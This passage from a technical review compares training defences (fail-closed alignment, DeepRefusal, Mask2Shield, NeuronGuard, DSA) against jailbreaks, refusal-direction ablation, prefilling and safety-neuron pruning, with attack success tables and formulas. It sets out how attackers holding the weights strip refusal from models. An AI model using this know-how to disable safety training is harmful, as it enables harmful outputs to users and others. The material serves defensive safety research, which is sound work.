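$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - q_\ell\, m_{\ell,t}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is a random switch for layer $\ell$, and $m_{\ell,t}$ is a random switch for token $t$ at that layer. Each is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the model loses the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token, chosen at random. To prepare the model for prefilling, Xie and colleagues also trained it on answers that open with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then turn into a refusal.

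In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded on 0.2% of requests, down from 92.5%, and prefilling attacks succeeded on 0.4%, down from 86.8%. Without the harmful openings, the model still withstood removal of the direction, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time, so the two gains had different causes. Llama-2-7B was less secure against removal, which succeeded 36.9% of the time, and requests disguised as code still worked on Mistral-7B 73.5% of the time.

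The random removal also made Llama-3-8B refuse more harmless prompts. It refused 20.0% of them when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same data without removing the direction, 28.5% with the switches at one half, and 49.5% when they removed the direction everywhere. They also tried re-estimating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found the estimates unstable. Attacks that removed the direction from the resulting model succeeded 75.8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's own results.

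### Ten rounds of removal and retraining

In engineering, a system fails closed if a fault makes it deny access, like an electric lock that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in ordinary models fails open. A model may represent refusal along several directions, but it often stops refusing when it loses just one. Coalson and Hong wanted models to have several directions that can each produce a refusal without the others. ReFAT and DeepRefusal don't ensure this, because they remove only one direction at any given layer.

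Their training, published in February 2026, repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is missing, at all layers and tokens.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version of the model that did best on 50 separate harmful prompts. To find each direction, they started from the usual difference between averages and used a gradient-guided search to look for a direction that causes refusals when added and prevents them when removed.

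Removing several directions takes more care than removing one, because they may overlap. Let the columns of $\mathbf{Q}_k$ be perpendicular directions of length one that together span the first $k$ directions on the list. The projection is then

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}_k \mathbf{Q}_k^\top \mathbf{h}$$

The product $\mathbf{Q}_k^\top \mathbf{h}$ contains the activation's components along the perpendicular directions, and multiplying by $\mathbf{Q}_k$ turns them back into a vector to subtract. Suppose the directions to remove are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3, 4, 5), so its components along them are 3 and 5. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0, 0) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (−3, 0, 5), which still has a component of −3 along the first direction. The projection instead uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular and span the same plane. It leaves (0, 0, 5),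 which has no component along either original direction or any mixture of them.

The retraining step minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}$$

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ \text{directions removed})$$

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \sum_t \sum_v P_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The first part of the loss applies to harmful requests. It sums the negative log-probability of each token $y_t$ of a refusal when all the listed directions are removed from the model's activations. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1 adds nothing. The model can lower this loss only by producing the refusal from what remains in its activations.

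The second part applies to harmless requests, where the model keeps all its directions. It compares the new model's probability $P$ for every possible next token $v$ with the original model's probability $P_0$. If the original gave two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new model gives them 0.5 each, that position adds 0.19, while matching probabilities add nothing. $\lambda$ weights this part, and Coalson and Hong set it to 1. In their trials on Gemma2-2B, leaving this part out reduced compliance with harmless requests to 41%.

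The training examples were the model's own earlier answers to 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones. Of the harmless requests, 200 came from XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Answers from other sources gave worse protection, perhaps because the model learned their style along with the refusals.

Each new direction must be independent of the earlier ones, but the test for this is weak. A candidate of length one passes if its component outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a direction less than a thousandth of a degree from an earlier one could qualify. The search would be unlikely to pick such a direction if the previous round of training had worked, but finding ten directions does not guarantee that the model has ten separate ways to refuse.

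### Six jailbreaks on five models

Coalson and Hong tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against every defended model. The other three attacks don't adjust to the model: prompts that people shared online, PAP, which rewords requests persuasively, and FlipAttack, which disguises their wording. The table gives averages over the five models:

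| Defence | Attack success | Compliance on XSTest | Conversation score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

The 11.1% comes largely from one model, Gemma2-9B, which refusal training with harmful openings hardly protected. Attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time on that model and about 4% of the time, on average, on the other four.

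The most serious rival to fail-closed alignment is latent adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks on its activations. Continuous adversarial training uses attacks on the input embeddings instead. Searching for these attacks takes a lot of compute. Coalson and Hong count about eleven forward or backward passes per weight update for each of these methods, compared with about two for fail-closed alignment.

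Fail-closed alignment led latent adversarial training by 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from approximately zero to 0.89 points. Coalson and Hong report that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.051). On Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, latent adversarial training did slightly better. The two defences are about equally good against these attacks, and fail-closed alignment's clearer advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

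Even so, some models complied with considerably fewer harmless requests. Compliance on XSTest fell from 72% to 46% for Llama2-7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma2-9B. Llama2-7B's compliance fell even though Coalson and Hong had trained it on Llama3-8B's answers to the XSTest prompts instead of its own, because it was overcautious to begin with. With DeepRefusal, its compliance was 60%. Coalson and Hong's headline compliance rate of 88.5% averages XSTest with ordinary instructions, which every defended model nearly always followed. They tested each model on only 50 XSTest prompts, from the same collection as 200 of the training prompts, so compliance on unfamiliar prompts of this kind may be lower.

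Average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was only slightly lower, at 62.9%, than the undefended models' 63.4%. On Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model from IBM, fail-closed alignment lowered average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9% and raised XSTest compliance from 94% to 100%. DeepRefusal lowered attack success further, to 0.7%, but reduced XSTest compliance to 38%.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can keep trying. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, they succeeded on 14% of requests to the defended Llama2-7B and 12% to the defended Gemma2-2B, compared with 98% and 82% without a defence.

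### What the ten directions do

To test whether refusal had become redundant, Coalson and Hong removed the ten learned directions from Llama3-8B one by one, without restoring any. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. When they repeated the experiment on a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, attack success climbed steadily to 97%. That version had also learned several directions that could cause refusals, but it needed at least some of them to refuse.

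This comparison is the best evidence for the method, because both versions went through the same rounds of training. On Gemma2-2B, the version that removed one direction at a time also let through about five times as many jailbreak attacks as the other. Protection on that model kept improving until the seventh round, when the average success rate across four attacks reached 1.2%, down from 54.8% before training.

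But the 1% is limited evidence about the ten directions. The last round trains the model to refuse with all ten missing, so the experiment mostly confirms that this training carries over to new requests. The refusals in that condition must come from something outside the ten.

Other measurements suggest that the directions differ a good deal in importance. When Coalson and Hong added them to harmless requests one at a time, three brought compliance below 10%, and two more brought it below 80%. On harmful requests, only the first five were noticeably active, and the activity of the last five was close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

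Coalson and Hong also measured how jailbreaks affected the first five refusal directions. GCG reduced all five by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses every direction at once, but their figures support a weaker claim, that these attacks reduced all five directions without eliminating any.

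### A new direction after training

Someone who has the model's weights doesn't have to use the directions from training. They can look for a new one in the finished model. Coalson and Hong did this in two ways, using the standard difference between averages and the gradient-guided search, and removed each resulting direction on its own. Attacks on Llama3-8B then succeeded as follows:

| Defence | Standard direction | Direction found by search |
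|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0% | 17.0% |

One new direction therefore did far more damage to the fail-closed model than all ten old ones together (17% against 1%). The model had learned to work without the old directions but had come to depend partly on something else. Another round of training might fix that but leave the model vulnerable through another direction that has not yet been found.

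The two defences that did about as well in the last column never remove a refusal direction during training, so doing so gave no advantage on this model. Fail-closed alignment did better on Llama2-7B and the two Gemma models, where neither kind of removal succeeded against it more than 1.5% of the time. DeepRefusal's 16.0% and 37.5% are far above the 0.2% that Xie and colleagues reported for the same model.

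The results for latent adversarial training raise a question about the theory behind the method, that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing a refusal direction. If they did, a model that is easy to break by removing a direction should also be easy to jailbreak with prompts. On Gemma2-2B, removing a direction succeeded 47% of the time on average after latent adversarial training and 0.8% after fail-closed alignment, but jailbreak prompts succeeded only 3.3% and 1.1% of the time. Latent adversarial training did worse against both attacks, as the theory predicts, but its resistance to prompts must come largely from something other than resistance to removal.

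### Prefilling, FlipAttack and reasoning models

Prefilling succeeded against the defended Llama3-8B 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on how much of the answer the attacker supplied, even though the same model refused almost everything with ten directions missing. Xie and colleagues had found the same combination of results in the other model derived from the undefended one, when they trained it without harmful openings. As in Kwon's experiments, having several sources of refusal helped little against prefilling.

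On both Gemma models and on Qwen2.5-14B, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time after fail-closed training. Coalson and Hong don't explain why Llama3-8B is so much more vulnerable, but they accept that some models may also need training against prefilling. Training on harmful openings, as DeepRefusal does, is an obvious candidate, though nobody has yet tested it together with fail-closed training.

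FlipAttack succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the defended Gemma2-9B, compared with 82% for the undefended model. Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both reduced the rate to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that a more capable model may be better at decoding the disguised request, but this doesn't fit the result for their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, on which the attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

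None of the tested models writes out its reasoning before answering, and models that do may represent refusal differently. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (July 2026) found that removing one direction wasn't enough in models with 8 billion or more weights. In Qwen3-8B, attacks passed 50% success only after at least three directions were removed. These models may already have some of the redundancy that fail-closed training is meant to create. The training could also be harder to apply to them, because each round begins by finding a direction that controls refusal, and the usual searches found no such direction in GPT-OSS-20B.

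### Attackers who remove several directions

An attacker, like a defender, can go on to remove several directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that, on all eight models tested, removing two to seven directions together worked better than removing one. A defence tested only against the removal of one direction may therefore look stronger than it is.

Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, counted how many directions an attacker had to remove to bring refusals of harmful requests clearly below 30%. The attacker estimated a new direction after each removal. It took four removals for the original Llama-3.2-1B, and nine and twelve for two versions trained with ReFAT. But those two versions refused more than 20% of harmless prompts before any attack, compared with 7.8% for the original, so part of their apparent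 resistance may be a general tendency to refuse.

Merchan and colleagues also tried their own training method, which moves the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together. It raised the count to eleven with little over-refusal. However, the standard search for directions skips the last fifth of the layers, and when they included those layers, the count fell to three. The original model, tested in the same way, never dropped clearly below 30% even after twenty removals. The training had apparently moved refusal into layers that the usual attack skips. They add that someone who has the weights can easily remove even twenty directions.

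The earlier methods have also had mixed results in other hands. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained ReFAT and latent adversarial training on eight models and attacked them in five ways. They combined harmfulness, answer quality and general knowledge into one score, and on five of the eight models ReFAT scored below having no defence at all. On Qwen2.5-7B, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was as follows:

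| Attack | No defence | ReFAT | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Removing several directions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Prefilling | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.002 |

Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and ran the others at their published settings, so better tuning might help ReFAT. Oddly, they also found that removing several directions did less harm to the undefended model than removing one, the opposite of the result in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. But Coalson and Hong also had trouble with ReFAT, and left it out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results.

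*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested ReFAT, latent adversarial training or circuit breakers against an attacker who adapts over several phases of removal. On Llama-3-8B, such an attacker weakened these trained defences and reached 65% success against the paper's own decoy method. *Fool's Gold* (2026) adopts the rule that evaluators should derive their attacks afresh from the defended model. The test of fail-closed alignment is incomplete by that rule, because Coalson and Hong looked for new directions in the finished models but removed only one at a time. Nobody has reported what happens if the attacker keeps finding and removing new directions, or removes a new direction along with the ten old ones.

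An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama-3-8B with about ten minutes of training on one graphics processor, although preparing the examples took more work. Merchan and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues left retraining out of their tests, so a defence that withstands every attempt to remove directions might still fail against retraining.

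### No prompt attack aimed at all the directions

Coalson and Hong's prompt attacks were adaptive in one respect, since GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR could respond to the defended model's behaviour. But they kept their usual objectives, and none used the list of learned directions or searched for a prompt that would suppress all of those directions together. The only attack that did suppress them together edited activations, and the last round of training had prepared the model for that condition.

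The 1.6% is therefore good evidence of how the defence handles known jailbreaks, but not of how it would fare against someone who had studied it. JBShield's early results were also good, until Derya and Sunar designed an attack around its scores. A comparable test would give a white-box attacker the ten directions, plus any new ones found in the finished model, and count only prompts that still get a harmful answer.

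Such an attack might fail, because wording that lowers one direction could raise another or be so vague that the answer is no longer harmful. But PAIR and AutoDAN lowered the five active directions by between a quarter and more than a half without targeting any of them, so an attacker who did target them would probably lower them more.

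## Spreading refusal across neurons

Fail-closed alignment is meant to spread refusal over several directions, while other groups have tried to spread it over more neurons. In many open-weight models, much of the refusal behaviour seems to depend on a small share of the feed-forward neurons, which researchers call safety neurons. A model with these neurons removed refuses far fewer harmful requests but can still write coherent text.

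### How few neurons refusal depends on

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on only about 5% of the neurons. Attacks have needed fewer neurons. NeuroStrike, which several later groups use as a test, removed under 0.6% of the neurons in the layers it targeted. Its success rate averaged 76.9% across more than 20 open-weight models, according to *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (May 2026) reported that interfering with one neuron was enough to get past refusal in seven models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

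Researchers disagree about which parts of a model matter most for refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traced refusal mainly to feed-forward blocks, especially those in layers 8 to 11. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, which defines "neuron" more broadly, found the important neurons mostly in the attention blocks and reported that they make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

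Part of the disagreement may come from the search methods. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used two methods to find the rows of the weight matrices that most encouraged a model to comply with harmful requests, then removed those rows to make it refuse more. Each row produces one output number. The two methods' lists shared only 3% to 6% of their combined entries, yet removing the rows on either list increased refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime rose to between 82% and 95%, compared with only about 27% after removing random rows from the same layers.

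So the choice of rows mattered, but more than one choice worked. This is indirect evidence about safety neurons, because Eswar and colleagues removed parts that opposed refusal, not parts that supported it. If the same is true of safety neurons, a defender who protects one set may leave an attacker several others to try.

### An attack that needs the weights

Removing neurons requires a copy of the weights, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot doesn't have. Once the neurons are removed, the attacker can send the harmful request in plain words, and a filter for jailbreak prompts would find nothing unusual in it. Defences against this attack matter mostly for models that anyone can download.

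The same attacker could also retrain the model or remove its refusal direction. Ying and colleagues exclude retraining and other unrestricted edits from their threat model. Their attacker may remove only a limited number of neurons, and the model must still write coherently afterwards. The defender aims to make refusal depend on so many neurons that removing them ruins the model before it becomes compliant.

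A defender could instead strengthen the existing safety neurons. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, amplified the output of safety neurons and of attention heads involved in refusal. Across six models, this raised the share of safe answers under the GCG prompt attack from 43.2% to 69.7%. But a model that depends more on a few neurons also loses more of its safety when an attacker removes them.

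### Freezing, masking and searching again

SafeNeuron, which Wang, Liang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, was an early attempt to create redundancy. It compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless inputs and marks the neurons that differ most. It then freezes these neurons, so that further training can't change them, and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. This is meant to make the other neurons learn to produce refusals too. However, the frozen neurons stay active, so the model can keep using them to refuse during training, which leaves the other neurons with less to learn.

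Mask2Shield switches the safety neurons off instead. Ying and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Find the safety neurons in the original model.
2. On each harmful example, set their activations to zero and train the model to refuse without them.
3. On each harmless example, leave all neurons active and train the model to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original.

This training can change every weight, including those of the masked neurons. But the masked neurons can't contribute to the refusal, so other neurons have to produce it. Ying and colleagues needed only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

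The comparison versions show that the choice of neurons mattered. After training without a mask, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to 220 of the attack's 313 requests. That number was 209 when training masked random neurons and 2 when it masked the same number of safety neurons. Results on two other models were similar. The harmless examples also mattered. Without them, between 27 and 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems contained typical refusal phrases, compared with none for the full method.

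NeuronGuard, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, keeps updating its list. It is meant for developers who are adapting a model to a task, such as classifying film reviews, and want to make its refusals more robust at the same time. At every layer, a small linear classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless requests. NeuronGuard selects the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate harm, and repeats the search every 200 training steps. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, it minimises

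$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{off}}(y \mid x) + D(P_{\text{off}} \,\|\, P)$$

Here $P$ is the model's output distribution with all neurons active, and $P_{\text{off}}$ is the distribution with the selected neurons switched off. The first two terms reward refusals in both conditions. The third measures the difference between the two distributions, so it rewards the model for behaving the same way with and without those neurons.

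The gradient from the developer's own task can conflict with the gradient from this safety loss. When it does, NeuronGuard picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the part that opposes the other. Without this step, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 92% to 59%.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, combined a fixed mask with dropout in Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA). They first estimate how much each neuron supports refusal, then keep the 8,000 highest-ranked neurons switched off throughout training. At every token, they also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons. The model has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones with these neurons off.

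| Defence | When it selects neurons | What happens to them in training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Once | They stay active, but their weights are frozen |
| Mask2Shield | Once | They are off for harmful examples |
| NeuronGuard | Every 200 steps | They are off in one of two passes over each harmful example |
| DSA | Once | They are always off, along with a random 15% of the others |

All four methods release an ordinary model with every neuron active, so the defences add no work when the model answers a request.

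### Keeping refusal from settling in a new small set

If the mask is fixed, the model could learn to move refusal from the masked neurons to another small group. An attacker who searches the finished model would find that group and remove it.

NeuronGuard's repeated search is meant to prevent this. If refusal moves to new neurons, the next search should find them and switch them off, forcing refusal to spread further. When Gao and colleagues searched only once, using SafeNeuron's selection method, NeuroStrike's success rate against a version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4% to 29%. When they kept their own method but searched every 800 steps instead of every 200, the rate rose from 4% to 26%.

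Another of their comparisons fits this explanation less well. When training still switched off the selected neurons and updated the list, but the loss lacked its third term, NeuroStrike succeeded 78% of the time. It succeeded 71% of the time after refusal training with no neurons switched off. Switching neurons off therefore gave no benefit on its own in this set-up. Mask2Shield worked without a term like the third one, so the difference may depend on other details of the training.

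DSA uses dropout for the same purpose. Xie, Shi and colleagues explain its effect with a simplified model in which the tendency to refuse is a sum of contributions:

$$r = b + \sum_j c_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\tilde r) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

In these formulas, $r$ is the refusal score, $c_j$ is the contribution of neuron $j$, and $b$ covers everything else. Dropout switches off each neuron with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate, so the disturbed score $\tilde r$ has the same average as $r$. The variance of $\tilde r$ depends on how the contributions are distributed across neurons.

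Suppose the contributions add up to 10 and $p$ is 0.15. If two neurons contribute 5 each, the sum of squares is 50 and the variance is 8.8. If ten neurons contribute 1 each, the sum of squares is 10 and the variance is 1.8. The training loss penalises a drop in the score more than it rewards an equal rise, so it favours the steadier model with ten contributors. That model also withstands pruning better, because removing its two strongest neurons lowers the score by 2 rather than 10.

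This argument applies to small changes around one state of the model. Xie, Shi and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee fully independent ways to refuse.

### Results after pruning

Xie, Shi and colleagues tested DSA with 313 harmful requests. Before sending them, the attacker searched each finished model afresh, as *Fool's Gold* recommends, and removed about 3,700 neurons. The table gives the number of harmful answers from four sizes of Qwen2.5, with Mask2Shield's results from its own paper:

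| Model | Original | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 137 | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 151 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 | 18 |

DSA reduced the count from between 248 and 279 to at most 30. Mask2Shield did better on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones, but the attacks in the two papers may have differed slightly. The SafeNeuron column also needs some caution, because Ying and colleagues say they copied its figures from SafeNeuron's designers. The DSA paper has exactly the same figures, probably also copied.

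DSA did little to reduce the model's usefulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 73.6% to 80.7%, and was 81.8% after pruning. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. The pruned model also answered all the ordinary requests in a separate test, so it wasn't avoiding harmful answers by refusing everything or writing nonsense.

Much of the improvement may have come from the training examples rather than from the masks and dropout. Xie, Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mask alone, with dropout alone, and with neither, which is ordinary training on refusals. These versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers after pruning, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for full DSA. Ordinary training helped much less in the Mask2Shield experiments, but those used fewer than a third as many harmful examples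 and a much lower learning rate.

Attackers can also prune repeatedly, searching for the most important neurons again after each round. The DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B still gave only 39 harmful answers after an attacker had removed 10,191 neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues also counted how many neurons they had to remove to weaken refusal by a set amount. This took 183 removals in the original model and 8,004 in the DSA model, about 44 times as many.

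Ying and colleagues removed growing shares of the neurons in a defended Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most important for safety, and found that heavy pruning destroys the model. At 5%, the model gave 18 harmful answers, and a second model classified about two thirds of all its answers as valid text. At 10%, the second model classified none as valid, yet the harmfulness judge still counted 16 as harmful, probably in error. Removing a random 5% produced only 2 harmful answers, so refusal still depended more on some neurons than on others.

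Mask2Shield also resisted TwinBreak, a pruning attack that selects neurons differently. On one standard set of harmful requests, TwinBreak succeeded 96% of the time on average against undefended models and at most 6% of the time against four defended ones. The loss of ability varied. On Gemma-7B, Mask2Shield lowered the mathematics score from 33.2% to 26.5%.

DSA failed on one model that reads images, LLaVA-1.5-7B. After pruning, the model gave harmful answers to 231 of 313 inputs with unsafe images, compared with 243 without DSA. Even before pruning, the DSA version gave 182 harmful answers. Xie, Shi and colleagues say that the method depends on how well the original model refuses, and LLaVA hardly refused these inputs.

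### NeuronGuard against prompts and adaptive attackers

Gao and colleagues argue that prompt jailbreaks and neuron removal exploit the same weakness, the concentration of safety in a few neurons. They therefore tested NeuronGuard against both. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on film reviews:

| Attack | No defence | Refusal training only | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
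| PAIR | 17% | 8% | 1% |
| TAP | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| Puzzler (indirect hints) | 29% | 11% | 1% |
| GCG | 35% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| NeuroStrike (removes neurons) | 89% | 71% | 4% |

Ordinary refusal training stopped most of the prompt attacks but did little against pruning. Che and colleagues also found that resistance to prompt attacks did not carry over to tampering.

The results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, with NeuroStrike succeeding 2% of the time on each. Accuracy on the developer's task usually fell by one to four percentage points, but Qwen's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 65% to 58%. Gao and colleagues measured usefulness only by accuracy on such tasks, which is a poor measure of over-refusal because a model can classify film reviews correctly and still refuse harmless questions about knives or medicines. NeuronGuard's safety loss contains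 no harmless requests that would discourage such refusals.

Two other attacks used full knowledge of the NeuronGuard defence. One repeated NeuronGuard's own search five times and removed the selected neurons after each round. It succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 83% on the undefended model. The other searched with small neural networks, which can detect combinations of neurons that a linear classifier misses. It succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 75% on the undefended model.

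These tests are useful, but both attacks were weaker than NeuroStrike on the undefended model, so they may not represent the worst case. Both attacks worked only by removing neurons. Gao and colleagues did not design a prompt attack around NeuronGuard or try to remove a refusal direction.

### What the formal bound assumes

Gao and colleagues also present a theorem according to which NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on the success of neuron attacks. Suppose a layer has $s$ safety neurons, the attacker can exploit each one with probability $\alpha$, and these events are independent. Let $\rho$ be the share of the safety neurons that NeuronGuard has found. The theorem compares two probabilities that the attacker can exploit at least one neuron:

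$$P_{\text{undefended}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{s}, \qquad P_{\text{defended}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$$

With ten safety neurons, $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.8, the first probability is 65% and the second is 19%. If the model behaves similarly enough with the found neurons on and off, the bound for the defended model is no higher than the bound for the undefended one. In this example, this requires an average difference between the two output distributions, measured by $D$, of at most about 0.11.

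NeuronGuard switches off the eight found neurons only during training. They are active in the released model, where the attacker can reach all ten neurons. The second formula assumes the eight are switched off and therefore out of reach, so it doesn't apply to the released model, and the calculation gives 65% again.

The theorem also assumes that an attacker needs to exploit only one neuron, so under it, spreading refusal over more neurons makes the model less safe. With 20 safety neurons instead of ten, the attacker's chance rises from 65% to 88%. Redundancy is meant to do the opposite, by letting the model still refuse when some of its safety neurons fail. If each of ten independent neurons could produce a refusal alone, the attacker would have to defeat all ten, with a chance of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

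Independence is doubtful too, because the neurons all write to the same residual stream and one edit there can affect many of them. The theorem also covers only attacks that make small changes to the original safety neurons, so it doesn't apply to retraining. Gao and colleagues say that developers can estimate the quantities in the bound from training data, but they give no estimates for their own models. The case for NeuronGuard therefore depends on the experiments, since the theorem doesn't describe the model that developers would release.

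### Many neurons can share one direction

The DSA experiments included an attack that removed the model's refusal direction instead of its neurons. The numbers of harmful answers to the 313 requests were as follows:

| Model | Attack | Original | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Removing neurons (the main test) | 279 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Removing one direction | 299 | 289 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Removing neurons (the main test) | 176 | 7 |
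| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Removing one direction | 133 | 17 |

On Qwen, DSA gave almost complete protection against pruning but almost none against removing one direction. Xie, Shi and colleagues call it "competitive" against the second attack, which still succeeded in 289 of 313 cases (92%). Anyone with the weights can choose either attack, so for this model DSA mainly blocks one of two easy attacks.

The two results are compatible because many neurons can write to the same direction, as many of OLMo-3's attention heads do. A neuron writes to the residual stream by multiplying a fixed vector of its own by its current activation. The contributions of all the neurons then add up. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses if the component along it is greater than 5. In one version of the model, a single neuron writes (4.8, 6.4), which has a component of 8. In another version,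 four neurons share the work:

| Neuron | Writes | Component along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 |
| B | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2 |
| D | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 |
| Total | (4.8, 6.4) | 8 |

If the attacker removes the only safety neuron in the first version, the component falls to 0 and the model complies. In the second version, removing neuron A still leaves a component of 6, and the model refuses. But directional ablation subtracts the whole component from the stream, whichever neurons wrote it, so both versions end up with a component of 0 and comply.

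To withstand this attack, the model needs a second refusal signal that doesn't lie along the first direction. Suppose the stream has a third coordinate, another neuron writes (0, 0, 8), and that signal alone can make later layers produce a refusal. Removing the first direction now leaves (0, 0, 8), so the model still refuses. But if only one neuron writes each signal, an attacker can disable refusal by removing two neurons. Refusal can therefore be spread over several directions without being spread over many neurons, and vice versa.

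The example is close to how some researchers define safety neurons. Chu and colleagues select the neurons whose contributions point most strongly along a single refusal direction at each layer, so many of the selected neurons could write much the same signal. The argument for DSA's dropout also uses a single score that sums all the contributions, so it supports having many contributors whether or not they share a direction.

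DSA's training switches off a random 15% of the neurons, which weakens many directions a little, and scales up the others, which restores each direction on average. Because this never removes a direction, the model can satisfy the training objective with thousands of neurons that all write along the same one. This probably explains the result on Qwen, though Xie, Shi and colleagues did not measure how many refusal directions the trained model had.

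The reason LLaMA-3.2-3B did so much better is less clear. The original Llama was already less vulnerable to the removal of its direction, with 133 harmful answers compared with Qwen's 299. Ordinary safety training on preferred answers, without any masks, lowered Llama's count to 55 but Qwen's only to 295. DSA may have added to a redundancy that Llama already had. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size.

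Ying and colleagues say that their tests of Mask2Shield don't cover the removal of directions. NeuronGuard could be especially vulnerable to this attack because Gao and colleagues trained every refusal towards a fixed template, and Labunets's experiments found that less varied refusals were easier to remove by removing directions. A developer could train with more varied refusals. When switching off the safety neurons during training, the developer could also remove known refusal directions, as fail-closed alignment does.

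## Probes that read all layers in deployed systems

Training that spreads refusal over many neurons is meant to protect models that attackers can download and edit. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can rely more on monitoring, because users can't switch the monitor off or see its scores. Anthropic has built such a monitor, which reads every layer of the model at once.

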